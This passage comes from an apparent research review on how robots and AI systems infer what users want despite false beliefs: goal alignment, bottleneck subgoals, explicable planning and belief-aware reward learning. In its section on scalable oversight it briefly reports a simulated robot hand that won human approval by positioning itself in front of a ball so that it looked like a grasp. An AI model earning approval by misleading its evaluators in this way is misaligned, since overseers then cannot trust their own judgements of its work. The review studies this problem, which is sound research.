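The researchers then told the models to ask questions, and had another language model, which knew the goal, play the user. With the answers, Gemma's score in Blocksworld rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's score in Rovers fell from 52% to 37%. Both models had started adding facts that weren't part of the goal. Qwen did this in 36% of its answers, up from 11%. The simulated user also sometimes listed the entire goal, which left the models nothing to work out, and sometimes said things that were false.

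These were fairly small models, and Sikes and Sreedharan left paid models, which include the strongest, for later work. The scoring is also stricter than goal alignment requires. An extra fact that the robot can achieve only creates some unnecessary work, such as carrying the ladder to the cupboard. A missing fact is worse, and so is an extra fact that the robot can't achieve, because the robot may then give up on a task it could have done.

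### What the user's plan has to get right

The algorithm takes the user's model as given, which is a strong assumption. It also assumes that the plan would satisfy the user completely. If the user wants milk but forgets to include it in either the goal or the plan, milk isn't in Sᴴ and the robot will never ask about it. The plan helps only with things the user left out of the goal but included in the steps, and only if the robot has fluents for them.

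Side effects need special treatment. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, describe a user who asks a robot to water some plants under heat lamps and expects it to use a watering can, not knowing that it can use a hose. The robot sprays the plants with the hose, the water shatters the hot lamps, and the greenhouse catches fire. If Sᴴ contains only the fact that the plants are watered, the state in which the greenhouse is burning still includes all of Sᴴ, so the robot has no reason to ask.

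Mechergui and Sreedharan's solution is to add negated facts, such as "the greenhouse is not on fire". These are true in the state the user imagines, so the robot has to preserve them or ask. But if every fact has a negated partner, a state that includes all of Sᴴ must be identical to Sᴴ. The robot could then skip the questions only by reproducing Sᴴ exactly, which would happen much less often than 13 times in 25. The tests evidently left out most negated facts, since one Blocksworld problem had only three undecided facts. Someone has to decide which side effects are worth listing, which is close to the user's original problem.

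Sikes and colleagues count side effects directly. Their measure, *goal state divergence*, is the set of facts true in either the state the user expected or the state the robot reached, but not in both. If the fire and the broken lamps are the only differences in the greenhouse, the divergence has two members. A designer changes the surroundings, for example by removing the hose or covering the lamps, instead of having the robot ask the user questions.

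The designer may not know which plan the user has in mind, so the method computes the smallest and largest divergence that any pair of plans could produce. It then searches for the cheapest changes that keep both numbers under chosen limits. If the largest divergence comes from a plan that nobody would expect, the method can require more changes than the greenhouse needs.

### Matching the behaviour instead of the outcome

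A robot could also follow the user's plan as closely as it can, an approach called *explicable planning* that is older than goal alignment. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) defines an explicable plan as one that achieves the goal with the lowest sum of its own cost and its distance from the plan the user expects. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) measures closeness by cost instead. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan's cost in the user's model must be close to that of the best plan in that model.

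Kulkarni and colleagues built one user's model from the answers of 20 licensed drivers, who all said that a self-driving car should signal before it changes lanes. A car that moves over first and signals afterwards still reaches the right lane, but its last action makes no sense to the people watching. In 13 new driving problems, people rated more of the car's actions as explicable when it followed the explicable plan rather than the most efficient one. The explicable plan was less efficient in seven of the problems. A Fetch robot also gave up some efficiency when it delivered drinks and electronic devices on separate trips, because people thought it risky to put both on one tray.

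The tea story shows how this differs from goal alignment. One of the paper's distance measures divides the number of actions that two plans share by the number of distinct actions in the two plans combined, then subtracts the result from 1. Here are three things the robot could do when told only to make tea.

| Robot's plan | Steps | Distance from the user's plan | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea from the nearest leaves | 1 | 0.8 | poor |
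| Fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, make tea from the nearest leaves | 3 | 0.4 | poor |
| Raise the arm, take the good leaves, make tea | 3 | 0.67 | good |

In the plan closest to the user's, the robot brings out the ladder and then makes bad tea. If it chooses the plan with the lowest total of steps and distance, it makes bad tea without the ladder. The plan for good tea has the highest total, 3.67.

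Explicable planning normally assumes that the robot has the complete goal, so this comparison isn't quite fair. If the goal included good leaves, only the third plan would qualify. A robot could use both methods, first working out what the user wants and then picking the least surprising way to do it.

Sometimes the robot's behaviour is part of what the user wants. A passenger whose car arrives on time after sharp lane changes may still be unhappy with the ride. Goal alignment can handle this with fluents that record what happened along the way, such as "the car never swerved". The robot would then treat a smooth ride as another fact in the state the user imagined, and ask the user about it if it couldn't provide one.

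## Finding subgoals the user thought unavoidable

Many users state only a goal, and the robot has only a rough idea of what they believe. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes how a robot can still infer some of what they left out. In its main example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre. They would like to see the centre, but they don't mention it because they think every route to the museum goes through it. The robot plans a trip by metro, so the tourist doesn't see the centre.

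### Places on every route

A *bottleneck state* is one that lies on every path from the start to the goal. An *implicit subgoal* is a bottleneck in the user's model that the user also wants the robot to visit. The river crossing and the centre are both bottlenecks in the tourist's model, but neither is in the robot's. If the tourist doesn't care about the river, only the centre is an implicit subgoal.

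The must-reach list that Mechergui and Sreedharan derive from a reward is similar to a set of bottlenecks, but it contains the states that every optimal policy visits. A bottleneck lies on the bad routes as well as the good ones, so the robot can find it without assuming that the user plans well. But fewer states qualify as bottlenecks.

A policy *achieves* the implicit subgoals if every run that reaches the goal passes through all of them. Runs that never reach the goal don't count against it, which can give odd results. Suppose one metro line always gets to the museum but stops in the centre on only 90% of runs. Another always stops in the centre but breaks down before reaching the museum half the time. By this definition, only the line that breaks down achieves the subgoal of stopping in the centre, though most tourists would surely prefer the other.

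### When the robot doesn't know the user's model

Goal alignment requires the user's exact model. Tulli and colleagues instead give the robot a set of possible user models, and the robot collects the bottlenecks of every model in the set. The set may be infinite, since two models can differ only in a probability.

Probabilities don't affect bottlenecks, however, because a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible. The robot can therefore *determinize* each model, replacing every action that has several possible results with separate actions that each have one certain result. A ferry that lands at the port 80% of the time and at the beach 20% of the time becomes two ferries, one that always lands at the port and one that always lands at the beach. The same two ferries would replace it if the odds were 70% and 30%.

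A *landmark* is a condition that must hold at some point in every successful plan. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025) proves half of what this step needs, which is that every landmark of the determinized model is also a landmark of the original. This is true because any successful run in the original model visits the same states as some plan in the determinized one. The other half is the converse, which holds for bottlenecks because every path in the determinized model has some chance of happening in the original.

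With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many determinized models, but the number can be enormous. A 4 by 4 grid has 256 ordered pairs of cells, and a model may or may not allow a direct move for each pair. That gives 2²⁵⁶ possible models, or about 10⁷⁷. The experiments used at most 20.

To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the robot gives itself a reward for reaching the goal and a larger penalty for entering that state. If the best plan scores above zero, the robot can reach the goal without entering the state. The robot has to run this test on the determinized model. In the original model, a tourist who could travel only by ferry would land at the port on most runs, and the penalty would outweigh the reward even though the port is avoidable. Deleting the state from the map and searching for any remaining path to the goal would give the same answer.

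The pooled list contains every implicit subgoal if the set includes the user's real model. Tulli and colleagues call this a weak assumption, since the set could contain every model that the robot can express. But then the robot would learn nothing from the list. Every state would be a candidate, because for any state there is some model in which the only route to the goal passes through it.

A single model in which the goal is unreachable causes the same problem. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) notes that every fact is a landmark in a task with no solution, because no plan exists that could miss it. The robot should drop such models, since a user who thought the museum was unreachable wouldn't have asked for a route. After that, the robot can shorten the list further only if it knows more about the user.

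### Which candidates fit together

Suppose the robot ends up with three candidates: an old bridge, the main square and a tower. The bridge is closed, but the tourist can get off the metro to see both the square and the tower, so these two are the largest set of candidates that the robot can satisfy together.

To find such sets, the robot first tries to plan a route through all the candidates. If it succeeds, it can set off without asking anything. Otherwise it drops one candidate at a time and tries again until it reaches sets it can satisfy. In the worst case it has to check every combination, which is 4,096 for 12 candidates.

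The robot has to plan for each set as a whole. As Chan and colleagues point out, a planner that pursues one landmark at a time can get stuck where it can't reach the next landmark or the goal. Tulli and colleagues add to each state a record of the candidates the robot has already visited, so the robot can walk up a dead-end street to the tower, return to the junction and then turn towards the museum. The record also slows planning because it adds states. With six candidates, a grid of 64 cells has 64 × 2⁶ = 4,096 states.

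The robot then finds the policy most likely to reach the goal after visiting the whole set, and checks whether that policy can ever reach the goal without visiting all of it. In the paper's 2026 version, this check can give the wrong answer. Ignoring discounting, the reliable metro line scores 0.9 and the unreliable one 0.5. The robot picks the reliable line, finds that it sometimes skips the centre, and wrongly concludes that no policy achieves the subgoal. The 2025 version also penalises reaching the goal with a subgoal missing, which prevents the mistake in this example if the penalty is more than four times the reward.

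The same information can be expressed as a list of conflicts. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) defines a *minimal unsolvable subset* as a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but where removing any one goal makes the rest achievable. The closed bridge is such a set by itself. If the metro forked, with the square on one branch, the tower on the other and no way back, the square and the tower would form a second set.

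### Choosing questions as a planning problem

The robot now has to decide what to ask. Tulli and colleagues treat this as a separate Markov decision process, in which a state is what the robot has learned so far. Each candidate is confirmed, ruled out or still open, so three candidates give 27 states. An action is a question about an open candidate, and the user is equally likely to say yes or no.

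As in goal alignment, the questions can end in two ways: either one policy can satisfy all the confirmed and open candidates together, or no policy can satisfy the confirmed ones. Writing B for the open candidates and K for the confirmed ones, the lowest expected cost of the remaining questions is

V(B, K) = min over s in B of [C(s) + P(yes)·V(B∖{s}, K∪{s}) + P(no)·V(B∖{s}, K)]

Here C(s) is the cost of asking about s, and B∖{s} is the set of open candidates without s. V is zero at either ending. The robot also gets a small bonus for ending with a set it can satisfy by a short route. The bonus is always smaller than the cost of one question, so it only breaks ties.

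Zhang and colleagues had already used this kind of decision process to compute the best possible questions about carpets and doors. Their robot started from a list of things it might disturb, whereas the tourist's robot gets its candidates from what the user may believe.

### Why to ask about the closed bridge first

Solving this process becomes slow as the list grows, but Tulli and colleagues prove that the robot can reduce the work by first asking about every candidate it can't reach, in any order, and then planning its questions only for the rest. Each unreachable candidate it settles this way cuts the number of states in the process to a third.

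In the simple version of the example, the tourist can see both the square and the tower, but the task is impossible if the tourist insists on the bridge. Otherwise, the robot can include the square and the tower without knowing whether the tourist wants them.

| When the robot asks about the bridge | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| First | 1 |
| Second | 2 |
| Last | 3 |

These numbers are the same whatever the tourist wants. The robot can't settle on a route until it has asked about the bridge, so any question it asks before that one is extra. A robot that asked in random order and stopped as soon as it could settle on a route would ask two questions on average.

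The proof relies on the claim that the robot must always settle an unreachable candidate eventually, which isn't quite true. If the square and the tower are on different branches of the metro and the tourist insists on both, the robot can report failure without asking about the bridge. The shortcut still works if yes and no are equally likely. Starting with the bridge takes 1.75 questions on average, while starting with the square takes 2.25. This is because one yes about the bridge proves the task impossible, but it takes at least two yes answers about reachable candidates to prove the same thing.

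It can fail if the answers aren't equally likely. Suppose the tourist wants the bridge with a probability of 0.1, and the square and the tower with a probability of 0.9 each. Starting with the bridge takes 2.71 questions on average, and starting with the square takes 2.09. Zhang and colleagues get the same figures in an example with the same structure, where two routes share one feature that the user will probably let the robot change, and each route has another feature that the user probably won't let it change. If the answers are independent and all questions count equally, asking about an unreachable candidate first is safe when the probability that the user wants it is at least 0.5.

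The order in which the robot asks about unreachable places can also matter. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews work on how to test a system at the lowest cost, such as a machine that fails if any one of its parts is faulty. If the parts fail independently, it is best to test them in increasing order of the test's cost divided by the probability that the part is faulty. By the same rule, if all questions take the same effort, the robot should first ask about the unreachable place the user is most likely to insist on. If that probability is 60% for a closed market and 10% for the bridge, asking about the market first takes 1.4 questions on average, compared with 1.9 when asking about the bridge first.

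Even odds seem too high for most bottlenecks, since people pass through many places on the way to a museum without caring about them. Even odds also make failure look very likely, because with five unreachable candidates, the chance that the user wants none of them is only 1 in 32.

### Tests on small grids

Tulli and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of grid: a maze, four rooms joined by doorways, a grid with puddles that reduce the robot's reward, and one with valuable and dangerous rocks. They ran each setting three times, and in the main tests the robot considered 20 possible user models. The table shows the average number of questions this robot asked alongside the average for a robot that asked about every bottleneck.

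| Grid | 4 by 4 | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6 instead of 3.9 | 3.8 instead of 6.8 | 3.2 instead of 11.6 |
| Four rooms | 2.0 instead of 3.7 | 3.2 instead of 3.7 | 3.2 instead of 3.2 |
| Puddles | 3.3 instead of 4.8 | 4.3 instead of 7.7 | 3.2 instead of 11.6 |
| Rocks | 2.5 instead of 4.8 | 4.1 instead of 6.9 | 3.2 instead of 11.6 |

The paper reports 22 to 41% fewer questions on the smallest grids and about 72% fewer on three of the four largest. These figures are very uncertain because each setting had only three runs. For the smallest maze, the average reduction was 22%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. For the smallest grid with four rooms, the reported reduction of 0% is inconsistent with the listed averages of 2.0 and 3.7 questions. The paper also presents several p-values as evidence of fewer questions, but its chart gives the same values for running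 times.

The three large reductions in questions on the 8 by 8 grids are probably not independent results either. Puddles and rocks change the reward but not where the robot can go, so they shouldn't affect the bottlenecks. On these grids, the step that filters out unreachable candidates took 308 to 325 seconds on a 64-core server, which is a long wait to spare the user about eight questions.

A robot that asks about everything is also a weak baseline. In the bridge example, the best order saves two questions compared with that robot, and a random order with the same stopping rule already saves one. The tables also don't separate runs that found a route from runs that reported failure. A single yes about an unreachable place ends the questions, so a low average number of questions could partly reflect tasks where the robot reported failure early.

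### Fifty-four people choose a robot

The 2025 experiments had no human participants, but the published version adds a study with 54 people recruited online. In one scenario, 28 participants wanted to visit a museum and pass the port on the way, and believed they would have to take a ferry. In the other, 26 asked for coffee and expected dark roast from the shelf. They believed the robot couldn't get into the fridge or the pantry, where the light roast was.

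Each participant watched videos of two robots doing the task. One robot asked about every possible location or action, which took 22 questions in the museum task and five in the coffee task. The other asked a single question about the critical bottleneck. Of the 54 participants, 37 said they would rather buy the robot that asked a single question (p = 0.009). The preference was clear in the museum task (20 of 28), but the result in the coffee task (17 of 26) could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

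This is decent evidence that people prefer one well-chosen question to a long list, though nearly a third chose the robot with the list. It is weaker evidence for the theory behind the question. The researchers assigned the participants' false beliefs and unstated wishes, so the study can't show how often real wishes are bottlenecks. It also didn't include a robot that asked nothing.

Participants' answers were also a problem, since only 68.1% matched what the best execution of the task required. On the questions about loading coffee beans, at least 96% didn't match. Tulli and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people's models differ from the robot's, which is plausible. But their algorithm is meant for people with false beliefs, and it assumes that they always answer correctly. Later work from the same group doesn't resolve this problem, because Sikes and Sreedharan used a language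 model in place of human users. Their reason was that experiments with people would be too expensive.

### Wishes that are not bottlenecks

The method can fail if the tourist knows about a ring road that avoids the centre but assumes that nobody would take it to the museum. The centre is then no longer a bottleneck in the tourist's model. Unless it is a bottleneck in another model in the set, the robot leaves it off the list, doesn't ask about it and takes the metro. A must-reach list based on optimal routes would still include the centre if the tourist expects the robot to take the best route.

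The method also misses wishes that the user could satisfy in more than one place. A tourist who wants a view of the river may believe every route crosses one of two bridges. Neither bridge is on every route, so neither is a bottleneck. The landmarks Chan and colleagues use are conditions rather than single states, so "on one of the two bridges" would qualify. But there are far more conditions than states to test. Even a 4 by 4 grid, with only 16 cells, has 65,536 groups of cells.

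Bottlenecks also cover only places the user wants the robot to visit. A tourist who is afraid of tunnels and has never heard of the metro won't think to rule out going underground, and no list of bottlenecks will prompt a question about it. Tulli and colleagues plan to extend the method to preferences about whole routes, written in a logic that can express what must happen along the way. These could include a rule such as "never go underground".

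## Estimating what the user believes and how the user reasons

Methods that infer intent from a reward, a plan or a bare goal all need the user's model, or at least a set of models that includes it. Users can't supply this model because they don't know which of their beliefs are false. The robot has to estimate their beliefs from what they do and say, which is difficult because their behaviour also depends on what they want and how well they reason.

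### One press, two explanations

Suppose a robot sees someone press the left of the two switches. The person may want the safe end state and believe that the left switch leads to it. Or they may want the unsafe end state, perhaps to test an alarm, and believe that the left switch leads to that one.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula for inferring goals and beliefs together. For a single action a, and a goal g and belief b that are independent at the start, it comes down to

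P(g, b | a) ∝ P(g)·P(b)·P(a | g, b)

The last term is the probability that someone with that goal and that belief would take the action. Suppose the person values the end state they want at 1 and the other at 0, chooses noisily with β = 3, and knows that the two switches lead to different places. If all four combinations start equally likely, the press has the following effect.

| The person wants | They think the left switch leads to | Probability of pressing left | Probability after the press |
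|---|---|---|---|
| the safe state | the safe state | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| the safe state | the unsafe state | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| the unsafe state | the safe state | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| the unsafe state | the unsafe state | 0.95 | 0.48 |

The robot has learned that the person's goal and belief probably match, but it still gives each goal a probability of one half. Seeing the same press a hundred times would rule out the two middle rows and leave the other two equally likely.

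The starting probabilities can break the tie, though not always correctly. If a person presses the left switch, which leads to the unsafe state, a robot that assumes people are right about switches 90% of the time and has no view about what they want becomes 86% sure that this person wants the unsafe state. A second robot makes the same assumption about switches but starts out 99% sure that people want to be safe. After the press, it is 94% sure that this person wants to be safe and 65% sure that they have mixed up the switches. The second robot does better because it starts with accurate information about what people want, which it could not have learned from the press.

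The robot could also ask the person where the left switch leads. If they say "to the safe state", the probability that they want the safe state rises to 95%, even if the robot had no view beforehand. Or the robot could watch how the person reacts to the result. Someone who ends up in the unsafe state and presses the other switch next time probably made a mistake the first time.

### Behaviour fits any goal

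Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They call everything that turns a person's reward into behaviour a *planner*, which includes the person's false beliefs and biases as well as their reasoning. An observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly looks for a planner p and a reward R that explain it, so that

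p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward, some planner satisfies this equation, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π. More observation can't help, since the observer already knows what the person would do in every state. Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem either, because whatever the robot does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

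When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help here. One very short explanation is that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. Another is that they get a reward for each thing they do at the moment they do it. Both are little longer than a description of the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account of human biases would be long.

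The opposite of the true explanation is also about as simple. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that negates every reward before applying p. In the switches example, a person who wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches behaves exactly like one who wants the unsafe state and hasn't mixed them up.

The simplicity argument depends on the programming language, because in a contrived language the true explanation could be the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state it for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has managed to define. Whatever the language, an observer needs some assumption, not drawn from watching people, about what they want or how they think. People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

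### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

One way to get the missing information is to watch people when their goal is already known. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses such tasks to learn how a person thinks their actions work, then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. If someone told to reach the safe state keeps pressing the left switch, they probably believe it leads there. If they later press the right switch with no stated goal, the robot can infer that they want the unsafe state.

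For longer tasks, the method assumes that the person chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

V(s′) = log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)), summed over the actions a′

Here E is the average over the next states s′ that the person expects, which may differ from what would really happen. The reward R is known, so the algorithm searches for the beliefs about next states that make the person's actions most probable.

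One task isn't enough, because if the person always heads for the same target, the algorithm may infer that they expect to reach it whatever they press. Reddy and colleagues suggest using several tasks with different targets. They also try a restriction that lets the person be wrong about which button does what, but only if some real action could produce each result they expect from the same state. In simulation, both changes made the estimated beliefs more accurate. The restriction suits a user who has mixed up the switches, but it would exclude one who thinks the robot can climb a ladder, because no real action puts the robot at the top.

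Once the robot has estimated the person's beliefs, it can correct their commands. It infers which state the person expects to reach and takes the action that actually leads there, so it would press the right switch when the person presses the left. Reddy and colleagues tested this with twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down between two flags. The learned beliefs explained the participants' actions better than the game's real physics did, and the researchers used them to help the participants play.

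The method assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same. If they learn how the switches work, the robot will keep reversing commands that are now correct. The robot's help may also prolong the mistake, because a person who presses the left switch and arrives safely has no reason to doubt their belief.

Known goals seem essential. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm can in principle run without them, but that learning the correct beliefs then usually becomes too difficult.

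### Learning rewards and beliefs together

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, try to learn both what a user wants and what the user believes about a robot from the user's ratings of it. In their example, a robot vacuum skips the living room because it can't grip the hardwood floor. The owner doesn't know this and gives it a low rating. A robot that doesn't account for the owner's mistaken belief may infer that the owner dislikes how it cleaned the other rooms.

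Their model assumes that people compare the robot's behaviour with what they would have expected from it. The expected rating is

highest rating × (π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

where π is the policy the person expects, given their reward and their beliefs. Suppose the scale goes up to 5 and the robot takes two actions, one that the person expected with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.4. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so the predicted rating is 3. Under this formula, a robot that finds an excellent shortcut gets a low rating if the shortcut is unexpected. Real users might be pleased.

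Gong and Zhang tested the method on a 7 by 7 grid with a good location and a bad one, using simulated raters who thought the robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. Two methods that assumed the raters' beliefs were correct learned the opposite of the true reward. The reward error was 12.2 for the new method and 26.7 for a version of it that always treated those beliefs as correct.

Participants then rated a robot that fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain. It can carry an umbrella, but may then spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid and others a wheeled robot, with 12 valid responses in each group. The humanoid was less likely to spill in the simulation, but people expected it to spill more (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale, p = 0.047). They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The new method recovered both differences from the ratings, while the version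 that assumed people's beliefs were correct wrongly inferred that they cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet. The groups were small, and the main check on what people wanted was one survey question, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't apply directly to their method, because the method fixes how people plan and leaves only the reward and the beliefs open. But the calculation with the switches also used a fixed planning rule, and the two explanations still tied. Gong and Zhang accept that the ambiguity remains, and that learning beliefs as well as rewards makes it worse. Their method settles on an answer partly because it starts with assumptions about which rewards and beliefs are likely.

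### How much beliefs change feedback

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed, without testing it, that false beliefs distort people's feedback on sequences of actions. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this assumption in a randomized trial with 211 people. Participants helped an elf plan a route to a cookie past holes in the ground. Both groups had the same goal, but one read that the ground was stable and the edges were safe, while the other read that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the holes.

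Participants then gave feedback by choosing between routes, dragging points to correct routes, and placing obstacles to make Elfie replan. Those who had read that the ground was safe favoured more direct routes. The difference was about one standard deviation when the study's direct and indirect effects were added together, and it didn't depend detectably on the kind of feedback. So switching from comparisons to corrections probably won't get rid of the problem.

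Participants had also rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route near the edge. These ratings predicted their later feedback, which suggests that even one question about a user's beliefs can be useful. But the ratings accounted for only about a third to half of the instructions' effect. Some participants may have treated the instructions as a hint about which routes to pick, although the researchers worded them as facts about the ground to discourage this.

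The trial shows what happens when people have just been given a belief. Most participants were students, the two descriptions were extreme, and nobody saw Elfie walk the route. People who watch a robot work might correct some of their mistaken beliefs about it, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious user may never let the robot try the action that would prove the user wrong. They also cite a 2025 study by Dandekar and colleagues, which found that people's beliefs about what an agent can do affect which behaviour they say they prefer.

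### What an evaluator thinks the AI did

A person can also misjudge behaviour after the fact. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes they approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believes happened. If the robot knows that the evaluator thought they saw a grasp, the approval is good evidence that they want the ball grasped.

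They describe behaviour by features. Let λᵢ(ξ) be how strongly feature i is really present in the behaviour ξ, let εᵢ(o) be how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after observing o, and let Rᵢ be how much they value it. The true value of the behaviour and the evaluator's score are then

G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ)·Rᵢ

score(o) = Σ εᵢ(o)·Rᵢ

The same values appear in both sums, so the robot can use the scores to find R and then calculate G. Suppose an evaluator scores two working programs that each contain a security hole, but notices the hole only in the first.

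| Program | Really contains | The evaluator believes it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | working code, a hole | working code, a hole | −4 |
| Second | working code, a hole | working code | 1 |

If a system considers only the real features, two equivalent programs have contradictory scores. Given what the evaluator noticed, the system can infer that working code is worth 1 and a hole is worth −5, so the second program is really worth −4.

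If the evaluator had scored only the second program, the value of a hole could be anything, including a positive number. Lang and Forré define the remaining *ambiguity* as every change in G that could come from changing R without changing any of the scores. A belief model is *complete* if there is no ambiguity. This is guaranteed if the feature strengths of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature strengths that the evaluator believes they have observed. The evaluator can therefore miss a problem most of the time, as long as they notice it at least once.

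Background knowledge can replace some observations. In another of their examples, a system learns a child's taste in stories from four features and needs scores for four suitably different stories. If it already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa, it needs only three.

All this requires knowing what the evaluator noticed. Suppose the system wrongly thinks that the evaluator half-noticed the hole in the second program, with a belief strength of 0.5. From the same two scores, it would infer that working code is worth 6 and a hole −10. It would still prefer code without holes, but it would give up far too much of anything else to get working code. Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximately correct belief models for later work.

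They do prove that the model needn't use the evaluator's own concepts. A model leads to the correct G if it is complete and *covers* the true model, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of values and scores that the true model allows.

Lang and Forré suggest building one from a large AI model, using its internal activations as features. The system would learn R from activations that reflect only what the evaluator understood, then apply it to activations from the full behaviour. To get the evaluator's view, the system could hide from the model whatever was hidden from the evaluator, tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of the model. Lang and Forré call this part of the proposal speculative and note that a model told to imitate a person may change what it writes without changing its internal activations.

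The paper contains proofs and small worked examples but no experiments. In the most detailed example, a hand presses a button on a 2 by 2 grid, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. The feedback determines the true values if the system knows that only pressing matters and that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the grid is. Without the second assumption, some ambiguity remains.

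### Mistakes that are not noise

Users with correct beliefs can still reason badly. The usual noisy-rational model treats their mistakes as random, but Armstrong and Mindermann list several that aren't, such as those caused by forgetfulness, limited planning and preferences that change as a reward gets closer. Suppose someone likes good tea but forgets every morning that they have the good leaves, and uses poor ones instead. If the two differ in value by 1 and β is 3, a robot that uses the noisy-rational model and starts with even odds will conclude after three mornings that the odds are about 8,000 to 1 that the person prefers the poor leaves.

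The model also counts near-duplicates as separate options, whereas people tend to see them as one, as Shaheen and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Suppose the robot predicts a 73% chance that someone will pick the good leaves over the poor ones. If it then lists three nearly identical ways of fetching the poor leaves, the prediction falls to 48%, although nothing about the person has changed.

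People who write rewards also make systematic mistakes. Booth and colleagues (2023) studied trial-and-error reward design and attributed bad rewards to overfitting and invalid task specifications, neither of which is random noise. The designer in Van Roy's example makes another systematic mistake by rewarding a halfway state because it leads to the goal. A robot that expects this mistake can treat the smaller reward for the halfway state as a possible hint about how to reach the goal.

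People may also be careful about some things and careless about others. The robot that Merker and colleagues built to ask for new demonstrations gives each feature its own attention level. The probability that a person demonstrates the route τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ·θᵢ·φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) measures feature i along the route, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. The formula contains only the product of θᵢ and βᵢ, which is why demonstrations alone can't separate neglect from indifference. This is the problem of the two switches again, with attention in place of belief.

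To judge whether a feature varied enough to suggest the demonstrator neglected it, the robot compares that variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations, where it knows which features the demonstrator was optimising. After naming the doubtful features and receiving new demonstrations, the robot uses the new ones for those features and the old ones for everything else.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm carrying a mug. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned behaviour rose by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched it carry out its current plan. These changes are small, and they depended heavily on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When it gave every feature in every demonstration equal weight, quality fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the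 feature. When it used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

The explanation led people to concentrate on the named feature and let the others vary more. It also gave the robot a reason to use the special weighting, because the robot had directed their attention to that feature. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it. Another five preferred to watch the robot first, partly because this gave them a specific route to correct. However, people who had watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had trouble with. The task was simple, with only four features to consider, and the researchers had told everyone what they were.

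### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Every model of a person is wrong somewhere, so it matters how much its errors affect the inferred reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews several theoretical results on this. Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward. A robot that assumes noisy-rational choice can still find the right policies if the person takes the best action more often than any other, so it can misjudge how careful someone is without much harm. But the supervisor who has mixed up the switches usually takes the worse action, so more data would only make the robot more confident in the wrong goal.

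Hong and colleagues (2023) showed that when actions lie on a continuous scale, as steering angles do, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. This is a worst case, and a reward with the wrong values can still lead to the right action. But a robot whose model predicts a person's behaviour very accurately may still have misunderstood what the person wants.

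### Learning the link from examples

Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to predict the reward from behaviour, using examples for which the true reward is known, without modelling the person at all. If everyone in the data has mixed up the switches, the network learns that people who press left want the safe state, without representing any belief. If only half of them have mixed up the switches, and both goals are equally common, a press fits either goal and the network can do no better than predict the average of the two rewards.

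They tested this with a simulated robot arm. In one task the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only reached towards the goal, like someone pointing. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, a robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82. One trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and methods that imitate demonstrations scored 0 or less. In another test, the demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, at the extreme the mirror image of the goal. The network still inferred rewards that led to near-optimal behaviour, as long as the goal could be worked out from the place they reached for.

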